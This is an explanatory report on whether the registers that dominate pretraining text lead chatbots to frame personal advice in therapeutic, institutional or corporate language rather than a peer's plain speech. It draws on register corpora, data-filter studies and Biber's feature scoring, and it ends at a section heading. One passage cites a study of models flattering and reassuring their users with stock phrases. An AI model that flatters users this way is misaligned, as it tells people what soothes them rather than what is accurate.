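# Register dominance in pretraining data and the framing of AI advice

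## What is a register, and how can it frame advice?

A register is a variety of language tied to a particular situation, which is defined by who speaks to whom, through what medium and for what purpose. A clinic leaflet, a company memo and a chat between two friends can all discuss the same problem in the same English, yet few people would confuse them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, and people now ask them questions they might once have asked a friend. One hypothesis is that a few registers make up an outsized share of that text and shift the models' answers to personal questions toward the language of the clinic, the public office and the company. If so, the effect would go beyond tone, because a register tends to imply a view of what is wrong and who should do something about it.

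### Register and its neighbours

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as "a variety associated with a particular situation of use (including particular communicative purposes)". They describe each register by its situation, its common linguistic features, and the function that links the two. In their worked example, face-to-face conversation, the speakers are together, respond to each other, and may talk about their own lives, so conversation is full of *I*, *we*, *you* and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention private feelings, so news reports contain few of these features.

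On this account, the situation shapes the language: people use pronouns as they do because they are in a conversation. Very few registers have words or structures of their own. Conversation and news both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, and Biber built scales of register from such proportions. A single "boundaries" or "going forward" in a chatbot's answer is therefore very weak evidence of the answer's register.

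Registers can also be broad or narrow. Academic prose is one, and so are the methods sections of medical experiments. Gracheva (2023) adds that texts within one register vary a good deal. Biber argues in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* that the average patterns of a general corpus do not accurately describe any register. A language model that simply averaged its training text would therefore not sound like any particular register, which is a different fault from sounding like a leaflet.

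Linguists have used "register" and related terms so loosely that Lee (2001) tried to clarify them in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*. For Biber and Conrad, genre is the conventional structure of a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes, and a genre feature may occur only once. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), which follows Lee, notes that the same formal register can appear in academic prose and in a sonnet. Style covers features that are frequent for reasons of taste, as in one novelist's prose. Dialect belongs to groups of speakers, so a nurse from Glasgow changes register between the ward and the pub but speaks Glaswegian dialect in both.

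Topic is harder to separate from register. The University of Bamberg's glossary entry *Register* lists topic among the situational factors that influence the choice of register, along with the speaker's purpose and the relationship between speaker and hearer. But topic does not determine register, since grief can be the subject of a poem, an insurance letter or a text message. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) explains that researchers who classify texts by computer try to keep "stylistic" features apart from "topical" ones. In advice the two overlap, since the word "therapist" can indicate a topic, a register and a recommended remedy.

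### Four registers for personal trouble

Argamon describes a second account of register, from the school of the linguist Michael Halliday, with three variables: field (the type and domain of the talk), tenor (the relationship between speaker and audience) and mode (the channel and the organisation of the text). Tenor probably matters most for personal advice, which a counsellor might give to a client, an agency to the public, a manager to staff, or a friend to a friend.

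The therapeutic register is the language of counselling and self-care, and the best-measured part of clinical language. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared chatbots with a relationship forum on Reddit by counting words such as "boundaries", "self-worth", "healing" and "trauma", and separately counting expressions of empathy like "that sounds really hard". Two people also read 50 pairs of human and chatbot answers. In the 44 pairs where both saw a clear difference in therapeutic framing, they always agreed on which answer had more of it, so readers seem to recognise this register. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models flatter and reassure their users, gives stock phrases such as "be kind to yourself" and "talk to a therapist". Validation and open suggestions suit a counsellor, who hears one side of a story and is supposed to leave the decision to the client.

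Institutional register is the impersonal language in which public bodies and organisations inform, instruct and limit liability. Corporate register is the language of management, human resources, customer service and marketing. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) treats all web pages as one broad register whose purpose nobody can identify, because the web mixes so many. A government site might inform people about policies and procedures, for example, while a sales page markets something. Purposes like these suggest likely features of the language. An agency that writes for everyone at once will favour the third person, general statements, referrals and disclaimers. A manager who needs cooperation will favour goals, expectations, next steps and a consistently cheerful tone. These inferences from situation to language are less well supported than van Nuenen's word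 list, which was tested.

The peer register is how friends and forum members talk, with short sentences, guesses about the people involved, open blame and plain instructions. When someone on the Reddit forum asked about sharing rent with a partner who earns more, the favoured reply began "Pro-rate it by income." The forum is an imperfect model of peer talk, though. Its members freely borrow therapeutic words, especially "gaslighting" and "red flags", but use them as grounds for telling someone to leave. The voting system also rewards certainty, so, as van Nuenen warns, the forum is probably blunter than most people's friends.

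### One question, four answers

In this invented exchange, someone writes to a chatbot: "My brother hasn't called since Dad's funeral in March. We used to talk every week. What should I do?"

A therapeutic answer:

> I'm so sorry. It makes sense that this silence hurts, on top of everything you are already grieving. Be gentle with yourself, notice what comes up for you, and consider talking to a grief counsellor about what you need right now.

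An institutional answer:

> Changes in family contact are common after a bereavement. People who experience continuing distress should contact their doctor or a bereavement service. This information is general and does not replace professional advice.

A corporate answer:

> It sounds as though communication has slipped during a period of transition. Propose a short catch-up with your brother, share your expectations about staying in touch, and agree on a realistic schedule going forward.

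A peer answer:

> Ring him. He's probably in bits as well, and by now he's embarrassed about how long he's left it. If he doesn't pick up, go round on Saturday with some food and don't make a speech.

All four are polite enough and none is false. They disagree about what has happened.

| Register | The problem | Its cause | Who is to act | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic | The writer's hurt | Loss and silence | The writer, with a professional | Self-care and counselling |
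| Institutional | Distress after a bereavement | Bereavement in general | The writer, as a user of services | Referral |
| Corporate | A lapse in communication | A period of transition | The writer, then both siblings | A meeting and a schedule |
| Peer | A brother who has got stuck | His grief and embarrassment | The writer, today | A phone call, then a visit |

Each row is a frame. An answer's framing is what it presents as the problem, its cause, the person responsible and the fitting remedy. This definition is adapted from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), in which the communication scholar Robert Entman explains that a writer or speaker picks out certain parts of a situation and makes them stand out, and so promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a treatment. His example is American news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars abroad as the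 problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and offered support for the other side as the cure. In personal advice, the moral judgment is mostly about who is responsible. A text need not include all four elements, and the institutional answer above blames no one.

In Entman's account, what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. The therapeutic and institutional answers leave out the brother's own reasons, so a reader who had only those two might never consider that he is ashamed.

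Framing also has a narrower sense, in which only the wording changes. It comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Entman recounts. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it; when it was described as letting 400 die, 22 percent did. *News framing* calls this definition "rather narrow", and it would not cover the four answers, which differ in what they recommend as well as in their wording. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the reader, which applies to both senses. Someone who reads the paragraph about grief counselling may still ring the brother.

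Advice in one register can have the framing typical of another. "When you feel ready, you might gently reach out to your brother; hearing his voice could be healing for you both" is therapeutic in nearly every word, but it recommends the phone call a friend would suggest. A friend can also recommend therapy in casual language, as in "mate, see a counsellor". Register and framing are therefore linked by a tendency at most, though there is some reason to expect one. A leaflet writer cannot know the reader's brother and has to write about what all readers share, which is feelings and access to services. A chatbot user may have just spent three paragraphs describing the brother, so the chatbot has no need to be as general, but it may still follow the leaflet's habits. Van Nuenen makes a stronger claim, that the advice of chatbots and that of the forum are both "theories of problems, not merely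 response styles."

### How a chatbot learns to answer

A model goes through several stages of training before anyone asks it about a brother, and a register could enter at any of them.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that the model receives a passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the true next token more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over trillions of tokens. This quantity measures only how well the model predicts the text and does not distinguish good advice from bad.

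The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the question about the brother, it might produce another paragraph of the same letter, a stranger's reply, or a list of similar questions. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) left base models out of a comparison of machine and human registers because they tend not to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on examples of requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to Barolo. Modern systems often use millions, some of them machine-written. Whoever writes the examples sets their register, deliberately or not.

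In preference optimisation, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict the judges' preferences, then adjusts the language model toward answers that score highly. Another, direct preference optimisation, uses no separate reward model. *Position* (2025) describes a common objective as widening the gap between the log likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers. If the judges prefer warmth and caution, the model's answers will become warmer and more cautious.

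A chat model is a base model after such further training. The sequence varies in practice. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models whose training includes a "mid-training" stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. The smaller models also go through a brief preference stage to stop them from repeating themselves in loops, so a preference stage may be unrelated to tone.

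### The hypothesis as five claims

Barolo states the basic intuition in a clause: "overrepresented patterns in training data become overrepresented in outputs". For registers this is a conjecture with several steps in it, and the two fields it joins have only recently met. *Register Always Matters* (2025) presents itself as the first study, to its authors' knowledge, to connect register research with the selection of pretraining data. The steps are:

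1. Some registers dominate the training text, measured against a stated baseline (register dominance).
2. Models drift toward those registers and away from the one that the situation calls for (register drift).
3. The drift changes the framing of personal advice as well as its wording.
4. The shares of the registers in the pretraining data cause this.
5. The result departs from what users intend.

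Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, except that the fourth needs some drift to explain. If web text consisted largely of marketing while chat models wrote like counsellors, the first claim would be true but the fourth would be doubtful. A model might drift in its grammar, using more nouns and fewer pronouns, and still tell the writer to ring the brother. The pretraining text might also be reasonably balanced, and the counselling tone might come from cautious people writing fine-tuning examples. Van Nuenen found a marked difference in how chatbots and forum members frame the same troubles, but acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effect of averaging training data from that of later safety training.

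The fifth claim depends on the person asking. Someone whose brother has stopped getting in touch may want to know whether to call him, while someone in the same situation who has already called six times may want the counsellor's paragraph.

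## Which registers fill the text that models learn from?

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which have no register labels. Researchers have trained classifiers to label them, so anyone can check the hypothesis's first claim, that a few registers dominate, at least for open datasets. The labeled pages include a great deal of description, news and promotional text, but also more forum discussion and personal blogging than the hypothesis predicts.

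### Sorting pages by register

The usual labels go back to the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which the linguists Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies presented in 2015. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) describes CORE as the first dataset to cover the full range of registers on the searchable English web. Human annotators sorted its 48,452 documents into eight main registers with about 30 sub-registers, and later versions of the scheme add a ninth main class for machine-translated text. A document that mixes registers gets several labels and counts as a hybrid. If the letter about the silent brother appeared on a forum with replies underneath, it could be labeled as interactive discussion and also as opinion, since "advice" is a sub-register of opinion.

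Nobody can label trillions of words by hand, so researchers train a classifier on the hand-labelled pages. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, applied one to HPLT v2, a collection of web text in 193 languages. For each page, the classifier gives every label a certainty score. In the English figures, a page keeps all labels that score at least 0.4, so it may have none, one or several. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, averages 77 percent on the five languages it was trained on. People do only somewhat better, judging by Repo and colleagues, who had pairs of trained annotators label French and Swedish pages. Before any discussion, their agreement on the same measure was 78 percent for French and 84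 percent for Swedish.

*Register Always Matters* gives token counts for the deduplicated English part of HPLT v2. The counts are listed below with two sets of percentages, one for HPLT pages with a single label and one for the hand-labelled CORE.

| Main class | Typical text | HPLT v2, billions of tokens | HPLT v2, this label only | CORE, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 27.1% | 19.2% |
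| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 18.1% | 36.5% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 5.4% | 16.2% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Machine translation | Any translated page | 306 | 3.3% | no such class |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
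| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 20 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Several labels | Hybrids | | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| No label | | | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The token counts are not exact shares, because nearly a quarter of the English data carries more than one label, and a page with two labels may count towards both classes. The sub-register for descriptions of a thing or a person has 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion of the class it belongs to, so either the two counts follow different rules or one of them is wrong. The counts are reliable enough to show that description is very common and transcribed speech is rare, but probably not to rank persuasion above opinion.

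The shares also depend on how a dataset was compiled. Selling and other persuasive text is under 3 percent of CORE but between 17 and 24 percent of the hand-labelled samples that Repo and colleagues used for Finnish, French and Swedish, and they suspect that differences in compilation are the reason. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a later release that, for most languages other than English, removes near-copies across the whole collection instead of within each crawl. The most frequent sub-registers changed from blogs and encyclopedia articles in the earlier release to news reports and, for the larger European languages, descriptions with intent to sell. The team thinks the change in deduplication is the likely reason.

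### Where leaflets, memos and forum posts end up

The scheme has no clinical, institutional or corporate class. Text of those kinds is spread over several classes, and the full list of sub-registers shows roughly where. Legal terms, reports, FAQs and job descriptions belong to informational description, along with encyclopedia entries and research articles. Sales pages belong to informational persuasion. A clinic's page on grief might be an information blog, instructions or advice, depending on how it is written. The 695 billion tokens of informational description therefore include a lot of institutional prose and a lot of Wikipedia, in unknown proportions. Advice is especially hard to count because classifiers recognise it much less reliably than they do encyclopedia articles or sports reports.

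Much of the relevant language, such as company memos and counselling sessions, never reaches the web. Some private documents do leak into crawls as PDFs, but developers may remove them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of models released with its training data, describes removing PDFs that contained personal information and were of a type not meant for the public, such as bank statements. What remains is mostly what organisations write for the public, so a model is probably trained on many more careers pages than staff appraisals.

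Peer talk is plentiful. Interactive discussion has about three times as many tokens as how-to text and ten times as many as spoken text. The true amount on the web is probably higher, because Burchell and colleagues set their extraction tool to leave out comments. That setting would remove replies under a blog post but is more likely to keep a forum thread, where the replies are the main content.

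*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses a second labelling scheme, which comes closer to the distinctions that matter here. It sorts a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The paper defines format as a page's style, intent and venue, which is close to register. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier learned to imitate its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the two agreed on format about 92 percent of the time.

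Adding up their figures gives a rough measure of who wrote the corpus. Personal blogs make up 22.9 percent, comment sections and forums 8.3, user reviews 1.9, personal "about" pages 1.1 and question-and-answer forums 0.8, for a total of 35 percent. Organisations' product pages, news, "about" pages, customer support and legal notices make up 18 percent, including 11.5 percent from product pages. Individuals therefore wrote about twice as much of the corpus as organisations. The labels don't distinguish a bereaved sister's blog from a life coach's, so some therapeutic language must be counted under personal blogs. Still, these figures don't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which institutions and companies produce far more text than everyone else.

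### Overrepresented compared with what?

A register is overrepresented when its share of the training text exceeds its share of some baseline, so volume alone can't establish overrepresentation. The answer depends heavily on which baseline is used.

One possible baseline is everyday language use. Most people talk far more than they write, yet spoken text makes up only about 1 percent of the labelled HPLT tokens, and it is mainly material like interviews and speeches, with little ordinary chat. Nearly all writing is overrepresented by this measure, including forum posts, so it cannot explain why a chatbot would sound like a counsellor in particular.

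A fairer comparison would be between each register's share of all the advice people give each other, whether at home, by text message or at the doctor's, and its share of the advice in the training text. Neither figure is available, because private advice leaves little trace for a crawler to find and the classifiers are bad at finding public advice.

The third possibility is to compare texts on the same topic, for example by counting how many pages about bereavement or estranged siblings are leaflets and how many are forum threads. This baseline seems the most useful, because a model predicts a continuation from the words before it, so pages that resemble the user's question should matter more than pages on unrelated topics. Wettig and colleagues label every page for both topic and format, so their data would allow such a count. They report that the two are almost unrelated overall, with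 a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means independent and 1 means that either label determines the other. If that held for every topic, pages about relationships would contain much the same mix of formats as pages about anything else. But the figure summarises 576 combinations of topic and format, and pages about grief could easily be an exception.

The topics are also broad. "Social Life" includes family, friends, relationships and community, while "Health" includes mental health, nutrition and veterinary science. A page about a brother who stops calling after a funeral could go under either topic, perhaps depending on whether its author treats the silence as a family matter or a symptom. If so, framing would have affected the baseline before the comparison starts.

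### Training on one register at a time

*Register Always Matters* is mainly a training experiment. To measure how useful each register is as training data, Amanda Myntti and three colleagues at the University of Turku trained separate models on separate registers and gave them the same tests. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The team repeated the text of registers that had less than that, about three times over for spoken text. They used the version of HPLT v2 without the final cleaning, in case the cleaning rules had removed more of some registers than of others.

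The tests were nine standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Three cover science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), and one covers 57 school and professional subjects (MMLU). The others test common sense (CommonsenseQA), physical reasoning (PIQA), sentence completion (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and understanding social situations (SIQA). Every model averaged between 32 and 36 percent after the first 2 billion tokens, and the final scores were further apart.

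| Training text | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Hybrids of how-to and informational description | 46.5% |
| *All registers, unfiltered* | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or a person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News (a sub-register of narrative) | 41.8% |
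| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

Opinion did surprisingly well and news surprisingly badly, given that people tend to think of news as better-quality text. None of the nine main registers beat the unfiltered mixture on its own. The researchers then combined the strongest ones in equal parts. How-to text, descriptions and hybrids of the two reached 46.6 percent, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5, the best result in the study. Adding narrative then lowered the score to 47.2, adding discussion lowered it to 46.4, and finally adding spoken text left it almost unchanged at 46.5.

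Discussion may not have done harm itself. Each mixture was divided equally among its registers, so adding one reduced the share of the others, and Myntti's team acknowledges that forum talk may have contributed less than the text it displaced. Both mixtures containing discussion still beat the unfiltered data. The drop is also under one point and is based on one trained model per mixture. The standard errors from the evaluation software are about three points, though for an average that weights the benchmarks differently. The gap of more than six points between unfiltered text and commercial text is much more reliable.

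If a developer chose training data by scores like these, forum threads and interviews would be among the first things removed, and with them much of the text in which ordinary people answer each other's questions. A model trained on the remainder would have seen fewer replies like "Ring him." This is an inference, since the experiment did not examine how any of the models write, and none of the nine benchmarks includes requests for advice. SIQA comes closest, and scores on it changed little during training, by about three points at most. The researchers note that the benchmarks put a model trained on lyrics at a disadvantage because none of them measures poetic ability. The benchmarks also disadvantage a model trained on people helping each other with their families.

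However, commercial text scored even lower than forum talk. A developer who selected data by benchmark results would remove advertisements first, so this selection should reduce the corporate register as well as the peer one.

### What filters keep

Developers choose data in roughly this way, though they usually score pages for "quality" without considering register. Wettig and colleagues examined how two well-known quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a language model would rate as educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

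| Share of the text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Organisations' news and "about" pages | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
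| Social Life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The educational filter has much of the effect that the inference predicts. It roughly halves the share of comment sections and quadruples the share of knowledge articles, which are neutral, factual pieces from reputable sources. Topics change even more. Before filtering, there is about a third more text on health than on social life, and afterwards there is eleven times as much. A model trained on the filtered data would see far more writing about conditions and treatments than about family relationships. Some of the health writing will be personal, but most of it is presumably informative, since it passed a filter for educational value.

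DCLM-fasttext, by contrast, increases forums' share by half and removes most of what organisations write about themselves. So filtering does not necessarily drive out peer talk, though it may change which peer talk gets through. When Wettig and colleagues matched only a filter's proportions of topics and formats, and picked pages at random within them, they recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit on benchmarks but just 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's. DCLM-fasttext's benefit therefore appears to depend more on which pages it selects within each topic and format. If it selects forum replies because they resemble a chatbot's explanations, it would pass over the blunt ones, and a new model would learn partly from human writing that already sounds like an older model. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be a fairly direct way for a register to enter pretraining.

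The best mixture also depends on the benchmark. The researchers trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best one for a given test. The predicted mixture for MMLU has less Social Life (0.1 percent, down from 4.8) and more academic writing (16.8 percent, up from 2.7), with about the same share of comment sections. The one for HellaSwag has more Social Life (6.1 percent), fewer comment sections (4.8 percent) and a fifth of its data from tutorials. The researchers conclude that "data quality" depends on the intended tasks.

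*Olmo 3* describes a complete recipe that combines these choices. Its main pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent come from general web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs and 6.9 percent from code, with the rest from mathematical pages, scientific papers and a little Wikipedia. Academic PDFs made up only about 10 percent of the pool the developers had collected. They sorted the web pages by topic and quality, but not by format. They trained the quality filter on examples that include two collections of chatbot conversations, as well as answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then adjusted the proportions using small trial models, scored on benchmarks chosen to prioritise science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. Nobody directly sets the amount of forum talk or leaflet prose in the mix. It results from these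 other decisions, and the published proportions do not show it because the web pages were not sorted by format.

People worried about whose writing such filters remove before anyone studied the filters by register. *Register Always Matters* cites a 2022 paper by Gururangan and colleagues, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, on the danger that a filter's reference texts are biased in language, topic or demographics. Two years later, in *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure which topics, regions and occupations the filters amplify or suppress. The newer register studies look at kinds of pages instead of kinds of writers, but the two are connected because a retired plumber, for example, is more likely to post on a forum than to publish a knowledge article.

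### Machine-written text and undisclosed mixtures

All these counts are based on the assumption that people wrote the training text and developers selected it, which is less and less accurate. Burchell and colleagues removed only a limited amount of machine-generated text from HPLT v2, because it is hard to detect. Some developers also generate text on purpose. In synthetic rephrasing, a language model rewrites web pages, for instance as encyclopedia prose or as questions and answers, before another model trains on them. The facts on a page may survive, but the rewriting changes its register. A rambling thread about a family quarrel could become three tidy paragraphs on managing conflict. Labels assigned to the original pages would not reflect the change, so a dataset could be labeled as rich in forum talk but contain very little of it.

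Translation can have a similar effect across languages. Oepen and colleagues are machine-translating very high-quality English documents to produce extra training text for languages that have little. Any registers that the selection of documents favours will then be more common in those languages' training text too, regardless of how their speakers normally give advice.

Even this much is unknown for the most widely used chatbots. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe their training data in general terms, without publishing the text, filters, source proportions or amount of rephrasing. Meta has released the weights of its Llama 3 models, but Wettig and colleagues note that its report only briefly mentions using classifiers to reduce "over-represented" kinds of data. Outsiders can sometimes recover a little. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues worked out the data mixture of a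 private corpus from the rules by which a model splits text into tokens. Such rules reflect which strings of characters are frequent, which may be enough to distinguish code from prose, but probably not a leaflet from a letter to a friend.

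## How is the register of a text measured?

The hypothesis's second claim, that models drift from the register a situation calls for, is easier to test than the first because anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, even if its training text is private. The usual test counts grammatical features such as pronouns and passives. These counts are very good for telling a leaflet from a conversation, but researchers can learn little from them about what a piece of advice recommends, so those interested in framing also need other tools.

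### Counting features

The standard method is multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. The method scores a text on several scales, called dimensions, each built from grammatical features that tend to occur together. Biber used 67 features, including past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, passives, contractions and "private" verbs such as *think* and *know*.

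A program called a tagger first labels each word with its part of speech, and search rules then find the features. The program converts each count to a rate per 1,000 words so that long and short texts are comparable. The exceptions are average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words as a share of all words. That ratio falls as a text gets longer because writers repeat words, so Le Foll follows Biber in measuring it on the first 400 words by default (*Appendix C — Linguistic Features*).

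Some features are much more common than others. To stop the common ones from swamping the rest, Biber converted each rate to a standard score:

standard score = (rate in the text − mean rate in the reference corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the reference corpus

Biber's reference corpus averages 40.1 past-tense verbs per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 30.4. A text with 113 per 1,000 is therefore (113 − 40.1) ÷ 30.4 = 2.4 standard deviations above average.

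The text's dimension score is the sum of the standard scores for the features at one end of the dimension, minus the sum for those at the other end, if there are any. For example, Biber scores a piece of fiction on how narrative it is. Its standard scores are 2.4 for past-tense verbs, 4.2 for third-person pronouns, 4.1 for perfect verbs (*had gone*), 1.5 for verbs of speaking, 1.4 for negation with words like *no* and *neither*, and 2.3 for a type of participle clause. They add up to 15.9, which means the text is very narrative. A register's score is the average over its texts.

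Studies differ in how they combine the standard scores and which tagger they use. Biber added the scores without weights, while Nieth and colleagues describe a dimension score as a weighted combination. Nieth's team retagged a corpus of conversations that already had part-of-speech labels, because using a different tagger for one corpus would have biased the comparison. Biber's tagger is not freely available, and *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* points out that proprietary software limits who can try to reproduce a result. Because of these differences, it is safer to compare scores within a study than between studies.

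### Where the dimensions come from

Biber grouped features by how their rates vary together across a reference corpus, rather than deciding the groups in advance. The corpus contains 481 British and other English texts, about 960,000 words in all, from 23 registers that range from phone calls to official documents. Texts with many private verbs, for example, also tend to have many contractions and uses of *I*, and few nouns and prepositions.

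Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations between features. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related and in which direction. As a factor increases, features with large positive loadings on it become more common and those with large negative loadings become rarer.

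*Biber analyzer*, the guide to the free Python program pybiber, describes dropping any feature that correlates only weakly with all the others, then plotting how much variation each successive factor explains. The analyst uses the point where the curve levels off to choose how many factors to keep. A rotation then redescribes the same factors so that each feature loads mainly on one of them. Features usually count toward a dimension if their loading is above 0.35 or below −0.35. Biber assigned any feature that qualified for several dimensions only to the one where its loading was highest.

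The statistics produce unnamed groups of features. Biber named each group by reading the texts and working out what its features do for speakers and writers. A seventh factor was too weak to interpret, which left six dimensions.

| Dimension | High end | Low end | Some of the features involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | *I*, *you*, contractions and present tense raise the score; nouns, prepositions and long words lower it |
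| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, *he*, *she* and *they* raise it |
| 3 | Explicit, elaborated reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with *who* or *which* raise it; adverbs of time and place lower it |
| 4 | Overt persuasion | No overt persuasion | Infinitives, *will*, *should* and *if* raise it |
| 5 | Abstract and impersonal | Not abstract or impersonal | Passives and words like *therefore* raise it |
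| 6 | Information elaborated in real time | Little such elaboration | *That*-clauses, *this* and *those* raise it |

Published studies don't always treat the same end of a dimension as positive. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list situation-dependent reference as the positive end of Dimension 3, the reverse of Biber's arrangement. Comparing signs between papers therefore requires checking which end each one treats as positive.

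The first dimension is the obvious starting point for measuring advice, since institutional prose should fall toward its informational end and talk between friends toward its involved end. Dimension 5 may also help identify institutional language, because institutional writers often use the passive to avoid saying who does what. Dimension 4 includes some of the language of recommendation, but none of the 67 features counts imperatives, so the imperative in "Ring him" doesn't add to a text's score.

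The reference corpus is also getting old. Its conversations date from the 1960s and 1970s, and most of the speakers were British academics. A chatbot's "involved" score therefore depends on a comparison with a mixture that includes academics' phone calls but no text messages or forum threads. Researchers can avoid this by running a new factor analysis on their own corpus. Milička and colleagues use an existing Czech model with eight dimensions and 137 features, including one dimension for how much a text addresses its reader. Researchers with a large corpus of human advice could similarly derive dimensions specific to advice, which might be quite different from Biber's.

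### Two passages, scored by hand

The following invented passages could both answer the letter about the brother who stopped calling after a funeral. Each has exactly 50 words, counting a contraction as one word. The first comes from a leaflet:

> Contact between members of a family often changes in times of grief. Adults with signs of distress for six months should speak to a doctor or a nurse. The hospital keeps a list of groups in the area. Staff at the front desk can provide a printed copy on request.

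The second comes from a friend:

> He isn't angry with you. He's ashamed, and it's worse every week. I'd ring him on Saturday. If that's hard, you can send him a photo of your dad. I think he misses you, and I know you miss him. He'll cry when he hears your voice, and that's fine.

This simplified version uses six of the 28 features in the full first dimension, with Biber's published means and standard deviations. Since each passage has 50 words, each occurrence of a feature adds 20 to its rate per 1,000 words.

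| Feature | Biber's mean (standard deviation) | Leaflet: count, rate | Leaflet: standard score | Friend: count, rate | Friend: standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 13.5 (18.6) | 0, 0 | −0.73 | 7, 140 | 6.80 |
| First-person pronouns (+) | 27.2 (26.1) | 0, 0 | −1.04 | 3, 60 | 1.26 |
| Second-person pronouns (+) | 9.9 (13.8) | 0, 0 | −0.72 | 6, 120 | 7.98 |
| Present-tense verbs (+) | 77.7 (34.3) | 2, 40 | −1.10 | 10, 200 | 3.57 |
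| Nouns (−) | 180.5 (35.6) | 19, 380 | 5.60 | 5, 100 | −2.26 |
| Prepositions (−) | 110.5 (25.4) | 12, 240 | 5.10 | 3, 60 | −1.99 |

The leaflet's four positive features add up to −3.59. Subtracting 5.60 for nouns and 5.10 for prepositions gives −14.3, well toward the informational end. The friend's positive features add up to 19.61, and subtracting the negative scores for nouns and prepositions raises this to 23.9, well toward the involved end.

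The direction is right, but the numbers are too extreme to take seriously. One extra *you* raises the score by 1.45 points in a 50-word passage but by only 0.18 in a 400-word one. Nieth and colleagues regard the features as stable in texts of at least 400 tokens and cut both human and machine texts at about that length. Many answers to personal questions are shorter, and the score of any one of these means very little, though researchers can average over a large number of them.

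Longer samples don't remove the variation between texts, either. In 14 recorded face-to-face American conversations, with about 700 words taken from each, the rate of second-person pronouns ranged from 7 to 75 per 1,000 words. One conversation would therefore be a poor standard for the register.

Rare features can also have a large effect on the score. Direct questions with words like *what* and *why* are so uncommon in Biber's corpus that their standard deviation is only 0.6 per 1,000 words. Ending a 400-word chatbot answer with "What would help most right now?" adds about four points to the answer's involved score, so a stock closing line could make a leaflet look noticeably more like a conversation.

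### From scores to drift

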